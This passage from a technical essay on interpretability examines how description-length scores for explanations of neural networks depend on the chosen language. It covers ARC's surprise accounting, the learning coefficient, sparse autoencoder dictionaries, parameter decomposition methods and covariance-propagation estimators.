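| Two near-equalities | 22 | 22 |
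| Total | 40 | 33 |

ARC gives its total only as "around 40" and judges that it plausibly matches the bits of optimization, so a difference of 7 bits doesn't change its conclusion here. But the number of bits saved by accounting for symmetry grows quickly with the size of the network. Renumbering the n neurons in a layer doesn't change the function, so a description that distinguishes between the n! orderings can waste up to log₂(n!) bits. That is 44 bits for 16 neurons, more than ARC's whole explanation of the small network, and about 8,500 bits for 1,000 neurons (own calculation).

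There is good reason for a score to ignore these differences. Two networks that differ only in the numbering or scale of their neurons behave identically on every input, so a bit that tells them apart can't remove surprise about the behavior. As with the separate addresses for the circuit's wires, the language has many codewords where one would be enough. These symmetries come from the architecture, so we know them before seeing any weights.

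Rescaling the neurons adds no surprise, but the choice of standard form can affect the probability assigned to a fact about the weights. Suppose ARC had rescaled the neurons to make the output weights simple. The fact that b exceeds 1 would then have become a comparison between a product of two weights and a third weight. It is the same fact and should have the same probability, but someone who gives each weight even odds of exceeding 1 in whichever form they are using will get a different reference class from each form. Putting the distribution on the original weights and working out what it implies for the standardized ones avoids this problem.

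### The distribution behind each bit

Counting one bit for "this weight is larger than 1" assumes that half of all such weights are larger than 1. If only a fifth were, the two large recurrent weights would take 2.3 bits each and the two small ones 0.3 each, for a total of 5.3 bits instead of 4. Because two of the weights are above 1 and two are below, even odds give the lowest total of any assumption that applies the same odds to all four, so if even odds are wrong, ARC's count is too low (own calculation).

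The bit count for the near-equalities can vary more. Eleven bits means a probability of 1 in 2¹¹ that the ratio of the two coefficients lies within 1 part in 2¹¹ of 1, on either side. This assumes the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Another common choice for a positive number of unknown scale is a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling is equally likely. If the ratio could be anywhere from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰, each near-equality would take about 13.8 bits instead of 11. This adds 5.6 bits to the explanation, which brings ARC's total to 45.6 and the trimmed total to 38.6 (own calculation). Nothing about the network determines which of these distributions is right.

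The larger networks in *AlgZoo* depend more on such choices. One has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking its linear regions one at a time would take too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the trained weights to reduce the computation and the number of surprising facts. Unlike the freedom to renumber neurons, an approximate symmetry is specific to one set of weights, so stating it takes bits. ARC produced two estimates of the accuracy and roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling. It thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of this network, though it is less sure than for the small one. It also built an improved version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

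The next network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC found a pair of neurons nearly isolated from the rest. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one (or 0, if none was positive), and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons belong to the same subcircuit, which computes maximums that leave out one of the inputs. A hand-built network based on this idea, with 22 hidden neurons, reaches 99%. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not match to anything in the hand-built one, and the errors from the approximations accumulate. The trained network has no adequate accuracy estimate, and so no score. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret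 fully.

Even for the isolated pair, the number of bits depends heavily on the assumed distribution of weights. The pair is isolated if the 28 weights into it from the other 14 neurons are close to 0, say within 0.05. If weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, stating that one weight is this close to 0 takes 4.6 bits, and stating it for all 28 takes 130. If four-fifths of the weights in such networks are that close to 0 anyway, stating it for all 28 takes 9 bits (own calculation). The log-uniform distribution, which seemed harmless for a ratio, is useless here, because the numbers close to 0 span infinitely many orders of magnitude and their probability depends entirely on where the range is cut off.

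### Bits for a whole set of weights

ARC uses the number of bits in the weights as a ceiling on the length of an explanation. A region-by-region explanation of a deep network would need exponentially many checks and would soon be far longer than the list of weights. But the ceiling also depends on the description language. The 432-parameter network takes 13,824 bits at 32 bits per weight and 6,912 bits at 16 bits per weight.

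Fixed precision can also store one set of weights less accurately than another that computes the same function. Consider a neuron with an incoming weight of 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, stored on a grid with steps of 0.01. The grid represents both exactly, and their product is 0.4. Multiplying the incoming weight by 100 and dividing the outgoing weight by 100 gives 80 and 0.005, which compute the same function. But 0.005 is not on the grid, so the stored weight must be 0 or 0.01, and the product becomes 0 or 0.8 (own calculation).

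In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed avoiding fixed precision by describing a range of weights that work about equally well instead of one exact setting. The sender picks a setting at random from the range and transmits it very precisely. Once the receiver has the whole message, they can work out which random digits the sender used to pick the setting. Those digits could have carried another message, so they don't count toward the total. In this "bits-back" argument, the number of decimal places cancels out, leaving a net length of KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q, the distribution over the weights that work, from P, the distribution that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand.

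For example, suppose P is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the best value of a weight is 0.5. If the network can tolerate noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in this weight, the weight takes 2.8 bits. If it can tolerate only 0.01, the weight takes 6.1 bits. A weight that makes no difference takes 0 bits. These figures depend on the choice of P. If P had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the 2.8 bits would become 5.9, and a similar increase in every weight would add about 1,350 bits to the 432-parameter network (own calculation).

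A natural candidate for P is the random distribution from which training starts. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, used it for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million that randomly initialized weights would land in a region around the trained ones where the model's predictions hardly change. This is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits per weight of an ordinary high-precision copy (own calculation). The excess may be partly due to the method, which tends to underestimate the size of the region and so overestimate the bits. The starting distribution may also be a poor language for trained weights.

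### Flat minima and a change of coordinates

A region where the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, stays low is also called a flat minimum. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima need fewer bits to describe and so should generalize better to new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues challenged this argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) by using the same rescaling for which ARC counts no bits to change a network's apparent flatness at will.

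A network with one neuron, incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). If its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², both settings have zero loss, but the curvatures in the two weight directions add up to 4 at the first and about 200 at the second (own calculation). The volume of the low-loss region is also a poor measure, because the region is an endless strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and has infinite area for both settings. Dinh and colleagues proved that both problems occur in ReLU networks generally, and that a third measure, the worst loss within a fixed distance, can also be made large by rescaling.

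Arbitrary changes of coordinates can make almost any minimum look flat or sharp without changing any predictions. Flatness remains a useful empirical guide, but the debate over it has not been settled in its favor. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes synthetic tasks where both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly, and characterizes these models by the shape of their decision boundaries.

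As Dinh and colleagues note, the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't have this defect, because a change of coordinates transforms P and Q together. The noisy-weights length therefore stays the same under a change of units, but it can still change when the weights move to a different setting under the same P. If P is a standard bell curve for each weight, a small region around (10, 0.1) takes about 71 more bits to describe than the matching region around (1, 1), although the two networks compute the same function (own calculation). Adding up the probability of every setting that computes this function would remove the difference, but nobody knows how to find all of those settings in a real network.

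### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are partly redundant, offers a measure that survives a change of coordinates. Instead of the volume of the low-loss region, it uses the rate at which that volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. As ε goes to 0, in the simplest case,

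V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced for individual trained networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Specifying weights to within the tolerance takes −log₂ V(ε) bits, apart from a constant, so each halving of ε adds λ bits. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disk whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only 1/4. An ordinary model with d parameters and no redundancy has λ = d/2, and redundancy lowers λ.

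A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can change c but not λ, because it stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. In the one-neuron network above, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

The drawback is that c drops out, and c can be large. Suppose a layer of neurons has 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, and someone multiplies the incoming weights by 10 and divides the outgoing weights by 10. The volume of the region grows by a factor of 10⁹⁰, a difference of 299 bits. If λ is 20, halving ε fifteen times changes the volume by about the same number of bits (own calculation). Lau and colleagues state that the invariance holds only in the limit, and fails for the volume at any particular ε. Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume itself, partly because they wanted to compare quite different networks, for which c matters.

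Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Lau and colleagues tested whether this estimate is invariant to rescaling, as λ is in theory, by rescaling adjacent layers of small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same up to statistical error. However, they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling, which requires knowing what the rescaling was.

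Exact values of λ are known for a few kinds of network. Lau and colleagues checked their estimates against known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives formulas for shallow networks with quadratic neurons. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved that the loss curves upward in at most 2λ directions at a minimum. They also bounded the number of distinct behaviors near a global minimum, up to a given tolerance. This bound depends on λ but not explicitly on the number of parameters. Both of their results assume that the loss is an analytic function of the weights. The *AlgZoo* networks use ReLU, which has a kink at 0, so the results don't directly cover them.

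### Does it predict compression?

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected λ to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that n independent data points can be encoded with a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by λ log n, plus smaller terms. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ = d/2, which gives the familiar penalty of ½ log n per parameter. Their code gives shorter codewords to behaviors that occupy more of the weight space, a preference they say is deliberate.

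They then tested the idea on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. They rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed a finer grid. The relation was close to linear over long stretches of training, with R² of at least 0.98 for each model, although the fits leave out some checkpoints.

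This is decent evidence that the estimate tracks something about compressibility, but it doesn't confirm the theory's numbers. Both quantities rise during training, and the plots look much the same with the training step in place of λ, so another quantity that grew steadily might also have fit well. The theory gives a bit budget of about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) per weight. With estimates of λ in the hundreds and 6.9 billion weights, that is less than a millionth of a bit per weight at ε = 0.5 (own calculation). Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks and sensitivity to the sampler's settings among the problems with current estimates.

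The formula also gives an average that an evenly spaced grid can't always achieve. Suppose the loss depends on w₁² but not on w₂. A good code would use ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for w₁ and none for w₂, matching the formula's average. A grid with the same spacing in both directions uses ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for each weight, twice as many in total (own calculation).

The other compression methods gave weaker results, and some of the differences seem to come from the choice of description language. When Urdshals and colleagues added noise in proportion to each weight's size, models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. When they added the same amount of noise to every weight, the results were more complicated, probably because the weights change in size during training. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly gave the expected trend, except late in the training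 of the largest model. Removing attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words, gave results too jagged to compare with λ.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that nobody had compared λ with a known mechanism in models of this size. It adds that earlier work had not separated λ, or rather its estimate, from Fisher information, a standard and much older measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on its parameters.

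### The slope and the constant

For the 10-parameter network, λ measures how the number of bits grows as the error rate falls, but not the total number of bits. The error rate, used here as the loss, isn't a smooth function of the weights, but we can calculate the volume directly. Halving the error rate means making both near-equalities twice as precise, which takes 1 more bit each, so the exponent λ is 2. It is 2 whether a near-equality takes 11 bits or 13.8, and however the neurons are rescaled (own calculation).

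The other 11 bits in the trimmed count, for signs and sizes, are part of the constant, as are the 5.6 bits that separate the two distributions for the ratios. If negative weights were rarer than positive ones, the constant would change again, but the exponent would still be 2. Lau and colleagues can leave the prior out of their definition because any prior that is positive at the minimum affects only the constant. Surprise accounting must include the prior because the explanation cost is the total number of bits, not the rate at which that number grows.

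λ also doesn't show which facts explain the behavior. Someone who knew only that the exponent was 2 couldn't deduce that the network picks the smaller number, or how often it fails. The low-loss region is defined by the loss, so describing it as "the weights that work" assumes that the network succeeds. ARC's explanation also describes a region, but it uses signs, sizes and two near-equalities, from which a reader can deduce both what the network does and how often it fails.

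## Languages for features and components

The explanation of the 10-parameter network lists facts about individual weights. This approach works less well for larger networks, where a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated computations and a typical computation involves many neurons. Before counting bits, someone has to decide whether the explanation will describe single neurons, directions in activation space (fixed mixtures of neurons), or pieces of the weights.

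Each language makes some statements short and others long. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons, and a certain mixture of them is active whenever the text is in French. In a language that mentions only neurons, describing this mixture takes 768 coefficients, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. In a language with a numbered list of 25,000 directions that includes this one, pointing to it takes 14.6 bits. But "neuron 12 is always 0" is shorter in the first language, where pointing to the neuron takes 9.6 bits. If no direction on the list lines up with that neuron, describing it in the second language takes a combination of many directions (own calculation).

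The list of directions has to come from somewhere, and the result can depend on whether the score charges for it.

### When a learned basis pays for itself

Neurons in the same layer tend to be correlated, so a heuristic explanation in terms of neurons must include many connections. An explanation in a different basis, or set of directions used as coordinates, may need far fewer. But a basis that researchers have fitted to a network is itself a fact about that network, so stating it takes bits, just as defining a new word for the Boolean circuit did. A learned basis is worth using when it saves more surprise than stating it adds.

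Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and every pair is correlated. There are 4,950 pairs, so flagging each correlation with 1 bit takes 4,950 bits. The explanation can instead use rotated axes, chosen so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated. A rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 free numbers, one for each pair of axes, and stating them at 8 bits each takes 39,600 bits.

If the description language already includes the rotation, using it takes 4,950 fewer bits than using the flags. If a single explanation has to specify the rotation itself, it takes 34,650 more bits. If several behaviors share the rotation, and each would otherwise need its own flags, the two options take the same number of bits at 8 behaviors (own calculation).

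That break-even point assumes that one rotation removes the correlations on the inputs for all eight behaviors, but correlations between neurons usually vary with the input. If they don't vary, the eight explanations could also share one set of flags, and the rotation would always take more bits. The comparison is also uneven. A flag records only that two neurons are correlated, and the estimator computes how strongly, whereas the explanation has to include every number in the rotation. If the explanation in the neuron language also had to include the size of each correlation at 8 bits, it would take 39,600 bits too, and the two languages would need the same number of bits for a single behavior.

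A few well-chosen directions can be worth stating even for one behavior. If six common causes produce all the correlations, the explanation can state how strongly each cause affects each neuron. This takes 600 numbers, or 4,800 bits, slightly fewer than the flags take. With seven causes it takes 5,600 bits, which is more than the flags take (own calculation).

### Choosing a dictionary by its total bits

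A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. Researchers call these directions features and try to work out what each one represents. They usually train the autoencoder to be accurate while keeping the number of active features low. But a longer dictionary nearly always allows fewer active features, up to the absurd extreme of one entry for every activation pattern in the data.

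Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary by description length instead. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who already has the dictionary or receives it once. For each token (a word or part of a word), the sender lists the active features and how strong each one is. With L₀ active features on average, D entries in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, the message takes at most about

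L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits per token.

This method measures how briefly someone can describe a layer's activations, whereas surprise accounting measures how well an explanation accounts for a behavior. Both require deciding what to count in the total.

For one layer of the language model GPT-2, the paper uses an existing dictionary of 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per number, sending the active features takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the layer's 768 activations directly. A dictionary could instead have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this option, although its formula gives about 2,006 (own calculation). With either figure, the 25,000-feature dictionary gives the shortest description of the three.

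The formula omits the dictionary's length, on the grounds that it is fixed while the messages grow with the data. This dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. It saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so the savings exceed its length after about 39,000 tokens (own calculation). That is very little text for a language model, but more than some narrow behaviors would involve. The argument for omitting the length also fails for the dictionary with one entry per sequence, because that dictionary grows with the data. Counting the length would have ruled out that option immediately.

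The formula also doesn't count errors within a chosen tolerance. The GPT-2 dictionary accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with exact alternatives is slightly unfair. The comparison may be more unfair than they suggest. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and make up the same 7% of the variance in each of the 768 dimensions. Someone who has the approximate activations then needs ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92, fewer bits per dimension to specify the exact ones than someone who doesn't, which saves 1,473 bits in total. But sending the features takes 1,405 bits, so the net saving is only 69 bits per token, and it takes over two million tokens for the total saving to exceed the bits needed to describe the dictionary (own calculation).

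Even this small saving depends on the code. The formula counts bits for the order in which the sender lists the 65 features, the same waste that made separate addresses so long for the Boolean circuit. A code that specifies only which features are active reduces the 1,405 bits to about 1,107 and raises the net saving from 69 bits to 366 (own calculation).

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits, and calculated the description length from how often each feature took each value. Narrow dictionaries had many features active at once, and these looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries had few active features, but these looked like complete digits copied from the data. A dictionary of intermediate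 width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Selecting for sparsity alone would have led to the copied digits. However, the result comes from one small dataset, and the argument that strokes are the right features is based on how they look.

### The same features under another code

The precision used for feature strengths can change which dictionary size gives the shortest description. Doubling a dictionary adds 1 bit to the address of every active feature, so it shortens the description only if it reduces the number of active features enough. Suppose doubling the GPT-2 dictionary would reduce that number by 4%, from 65 to 62.4. The description would then grow from 1,405 to 1,411 bits at 7 bits per strength, but shrink from 1,990 to 1,972 bits at 16 bits per strength (own calculation). Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the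 precision by rounding until the error exceeds the tolerance, which removes one arbitrary choice but makes the result depend on the tolerance.

A more basic choice is whether to encode features separately or together. This matters for feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one entry for each feature, or it could have three entries: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so sparsity always favors splitting. Whether splitting shortens the description depends on how often the features occur together. If they are independent, the two-entry dictionary takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-entry dictionary takes 0.954. If they occur together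 on 5% of inputs, the two-entry dictionary still takes 0.938 bits, but the three-entry dictionary takes only 0.859 (own calculation).

These lengths assume that the sender encodes each feature independently. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption for concepts that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "bird". Suppose 20% of inputs involve an animal, and half of those involve a bird. One dictionary has the features "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. Another has "animal" and "bird", and "bird" can be active only when "animal" is.

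| Code (own calculation, bits per input) | "Bird" and "other animal" | "Animal" and "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Always send both features | 0.938 | 1.191 |
| Skip the second feature when the first one settles it | 0.922 | 0.922 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the 0.938 bits in the first row with the 0.922 in the second, and conclude that the hierarchical features always have the shorter description. But the same shortcut works for the other dictionary, because a sender who has just sent "bird" doesn't need to add that "other animal" is inactive. The two descriptions are equally long if both use the shortcut, and the hierarchical one is much longer if neither does.

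The two dictionaries tie because they distinguish the same three cases, so a code that makes full use of how often each case occurs must give them the same length. The same holds for feature splitting. When the two features occur together on 5% of inputs, a code for the four possible cases takes 0.848 bits with either dictionary (own calculation). Description length can differ between such dictionaries only if the code ignores some of the relationships between features.

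A good reason to ignore interactions among thousands of features is that people can't keep track of them all. Ayonrinde and colleagues require that an explanation of several features together be the sum of their separate explanations, a property they call independent additivity. This is sensible for human readers, but the requirement comes from the limits of human memory, not from counting the bits in a description.

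### Splitting the weights into components

A dictionary of features describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the weights produce those activations. Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to the weights. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looks for components that add up to the network's weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible used on any input. A neuron-by-neuron account of the network would also be accurate, but needlessly long.

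The measure of simplicity is rank. A matrix of rank one reads the activity along one direction and writes the result along another, and a matrix of rank r does this for r pairs of directions. With C components and α bits for each strength, every active component adds

α × rank + log₂ C

bits to the description of an input, where the rank is the total over all the network's matrices. If α is 0, rank makes no difference and all the components merge into one, which is just the original network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

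Gradient descent can't minimize these counts directly because they jump from one whole number to the next. APD therefore replaces rank with a smooth penalty. It also keeps only a user-set number of the most influential components for each batch of inputs and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

The tests used small networks in which the correct components are known. One network compresses 5 inputs into 2 hidden numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Its weight matrix has rank 2, so a standard method such as singular value decomposition can find at most 2 components, but APD found 5, one for each input. These components pointed in almost exactly the expected directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too small. A larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden numbers gave similar results.

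Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD found a component for each function. Switching off half of the components usually had little effect if the ones for the active inputs stayed on, and a large effect otherwise. Some components also computed part of another function. When the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, more of the components computed two functions.

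These results show that a short description can recover mechanisms that don't line up with neurons, but the description's length still depends on the network's architecture. With 1,000 components and α set to 8, a rank-one computation within a single layer takes about 18 bits each time the network uses it. If another network spreads essentially the same computation over two layers, with a rank-one piece in each, it takes about 26 bits (own calculation). *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges this problem and suggests that some version of the learning coefficient might provide a measure that doesn't depend on layers.

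*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD finds the correct mechanisms only for a very narrow range of settings. In particular, the user has to know roughly how many components each input needs, which nobody knows for a real network. The paper's method, SPD, uses only rank-one pieces, each within a single matrix, so there is no rank left to penalize. A learned function predicts how much of each piece the network needs on a given input. Training pushes these predictions towards 0 and checks them by shrinking the pieces predicted to be unneeded by random amounts, then comparing the output with the original network's.

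SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's main test networks, and in two harder ones where APD struggled. But SPD changed the training procedure as well as the measure of simplicity, so these results don't show that the new measure is closer to the truth. APD may have failed to find its own shortest description. SPD also still requires someone to group the rank-one pieces into larger components, and the right groups are obvious in a toy network but not in a language model.

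### Components of a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD, a successor of SPD, to a language model with 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 9,972 rank-one pieces that are used at least occasionally. The average token needs 205 of them. Pointing to a piece takes 13.3 bits, but writing one out takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The full list contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights it describes (own calculation). An explanation whose length included this list would be hardly any shorter than the network, so nearly all the savings depend on not counting the list or on sharing it among many behaviors.

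VPD also needed a different measure of simplicity, because rank alone can't separate some mechanisms. Suppose one piece responds to cats and another to cars, and both write along the same direction. Their sum still has rank one, because a single piece can read a mixture of the two input directions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that the simplest decomposition would have separate components for cats and cars. But if no input contains both, its formula counts one active rank-one component whether or not they are separate, so it doesn't favor separating them (own calculation). VPD adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than the frequency with which a piece is used, so two rarely used pieces are penalized less than one that does both jobs. The paper states that there is still no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

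Mechanisms that are always active pose the opposite problem. If every input uses the same two components, merging them shortens the description whatever the value of α, so two unrelated mechanisms count as one component. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter noted that circuits become much easier to separate once they are not in use nearly all the time.

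The size of the list makes little difference here, though it mattered a lot for sparse autoencoders. The researchers ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of available pieces, and the number in use stayed about the same. The transcoders they trained, which are dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation, used more features when more were available. VPD can't produce ever narrower pieces in the same way, because the output has to stay about the same when other pieces are partly switched on, and a piece made for one sentence would interfere with the rest.

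The unit of counting didn't much affect the comparison with transcoders either. For a given accuracy, VPD needed fewer active parts per matrix, fewer per reconstructed layer and fewer active parameters in total. But those results came from training each method on its standard objective. VPD no longer led consistently when the researchers trained and tested the methods on a range of shared objectives.

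It matters much more how strictly researchers test the pieces that an explanation leaves out. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six pieces that are enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895 when the other pieces are off. But if an adversary chooses how far to turn the other pieces back on, the probability falls below 0.0005. When the researchers searched for a set that withstands this interference, they found 150 pieces, which keep the probability at 0.443 against the adversary. Identifying the six pieces takes about 80 bits, and identifying the 150 takes about 1,990 (own calculation). A score based only on whether "her" is the likely next word would rank the six pieces higher, even though most of the computation is missing.

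The grouping of pieces into components also depends on choices that have had little testing. VPD's grouping method minimizes description length, but the researchers did not vary α very carefully. The method also considers only pieces that are active on the same token. Copying a word from earlier in a text can involve one piece at the earlier word and another at the current one. The method might never group those pieces, but a code that also recorded relationships between tokens could.

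There is some direct evidence that the grouping rule matters. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition method and the networks fixed and changed only the similarity measure used to group the pieces. Grouping pieces that are active together recovered the known mechanisms. Fisher similarity, which compares how the pieces affect the network's output, did not, although Mayner had predicted it would work best. The test was possible because the networks were small enough for researchers to derive the correct groups from the weights. Nobody has a list of correct groups to check against for the 67-million-parameter language model.

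## Languages for arguments, and information hidden in the estimator

A list of features, or of pieces of the weights, can't predict anything without an estimator that turns it into a number. The estimator determines both the argument space, which is the set of explanations it can accept, and what to assume about everything an explanation leaves out. The score usually counts the bits in the explanation but not those in the estimator, so moving information from the explanation into the estimator can lower the score without improving our understanding of the network.

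### Covariance propagation

Christiano, Neyman and Xu's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence includes an estimator simple enough to show what the argument and the estimator each contribute. It estimates the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers, without running the circuit on samples. The circuit's inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

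The estimator goes through the circuit one gate at a time and calculates the mean of each wire. For an addition gate, the mean of the sum is the sum of the means. For a multiplication gate,

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y.

By default, the estimator treats wires x and y as independent and sets their covariance to 0. An argument is a set of yes-or-no flags, one for each pair of wires. If a pair's flag is on, the estimator calculates that pair's covariance from the earlier gates and includes it.

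Suppose a circuit has inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, calculates a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ + z₃, and outputs ab. Both a and b have mean 0, so the default estimate is 0. But they share z₁, so their covariance and the true mean of the output are both 1. Turning on the flag for a and b corrects the estimate (own calculation). The estimator can derive the size of the covariance and the reason for it from the circuit, so the flag doesn't include either.

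Interpretability researchers already rely on defaults like this. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an image network in which an "early curve detector" neuron feeds a "late curve detector". Researchers explain the late detector by looking at the weights between the two neurons. They assume that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal, whereas a proof would have to rule one out.

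### Three measures of explanation cost

There are at least three ways to measure the cost of an argument like this:

- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the argument down.
- Information gain is how much more probable the true details of the network become when the argument replaces the default distribution. If the probability rises from Q to P, the gain is log₂(P/Q) bits.
- Computational cost is the number of operations the estimator performs when it uses the argument.

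Description length and information gain agree on Hilton's Boolean circuit. By default, each gate is an AND or an OR with equal probability, so each combination for a pair of gates has probability 1/4. Given the explanation that the two gates differ, the true combination has probability 1/2. The gain is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit, which is also the length of the answer "different". The same holds for the final OR gate and the 15 pairs of wires, so the full pattern is 23 bits by either measure.

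They agree here because the explanation only rules out possibilities. Ruling out half of them doubles the probability of the rest, so the gain equals the surprise of the stated fact under the default distribution.

The two measures stop agreeing when the estimator computes part of the answer. In the circuit above, a and b have a correlation of 0.5. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, replacing independence with the correct correlation gains −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits per input. That is 0.21 bits when the correlation is 0.5 and 4.5 bits when it is 0.999. The flag takes 1 bit in both cases, or 3.9 bits if the argument has to specify one of the 15 pairs of wires (own calculation). Over a thousand inputs, the gain would be a thousand times larger, but the flag would stay the same length. Attempts to prove that the two measures agree in general have failed, and it seems doubtful that they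 do.

The amount of computation doesn't depend on how we write the flags. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, propagating the means takes 10,000 multiplications, while propagating every covariance takes about 2 million (own calculation). But leftover surprise is measured in bits, so we can't add operations to it without choosing how many bits each operation counts as.

### Shrinking an explanation to one bit

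In a circuit with m wires, the flags form an m × m table, so an argument that tracks every covariance takes about m² bits. For 100 wires this is 10,000 bits, or 4,950 if the table lists each pair only once.

Suppose someone builds an estimator with two procedures, one that ignores all covariances and one that tracks them all. Its argument space has two members, so choosing between them takes 1 bit. Choosing the one that tracks covariances gives the same estimate and the same leftover surprise as turning every flag on, but the total is thousands of bits lower.

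An estimator can also hide only part of an explanation. For example, it could track every covariance except one by default, so that the explanation needs only a single flag. Switching to information gain doesn't help, because it measures the distance from the default, which is small when the default already includes nearly everything.

In the extreme case, the estimator contains the answer. Someone could measure the Boolean circuit's 256 outputs, store them in the estimator, and offer a choice between the stored outputs and coin flips. The explanation "use the stored outputs" then takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise. Its total is far lower than the full pattern's 23 bits, even though the full pattern shows why the circuit always outputs TRUE.

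Even the original count relies on the estimator. Fifteen bits describe which pairs of wires have matching NOTs, but the estimator needs the circuit's wiring and a rule for propagating correlations to turn these into correlations. Leaving both out of the count seems fair, since the wiring is given and the rule works for any circuit. But a rule that automatically checks for De Morgan duals would also work for any circuit, and with that rule in the estimator, the explanation could be empty and the total would be 0 bits.

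### Three possible guards

One remedy is to fix the estimator before anyone sees the weights. The estimator then can't contain the stored outputs, because computing them requires the weights. But it can still include an option to run the network on every possible input. That option contains no information about any particular network, and it also brings the total for the Boolean circuit down to 1 bit.

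Fixing the estimator in advance doesn't settle the choice between separate flags and a single switch, since anyone could have chosen either one beforehand. A sensible language would probably include both. A leading bit could indicate whether to track everything or read the flags, adding only 1 bit to every other explanation. "Track everything" is a short instruction, even though carrying it out takes a lot of work.

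Another remedy is to add the estimator's length to the score. This penalizes long stored answers heavily but short ones only slightly. Storing a network's accuracy to the nearest 0.1 percentage point takes only about 10 bits, compared with the 40 bits in ARC's explanation of its 10-parameter network (own calculation), so an explanation that simply states the answer would still score well.

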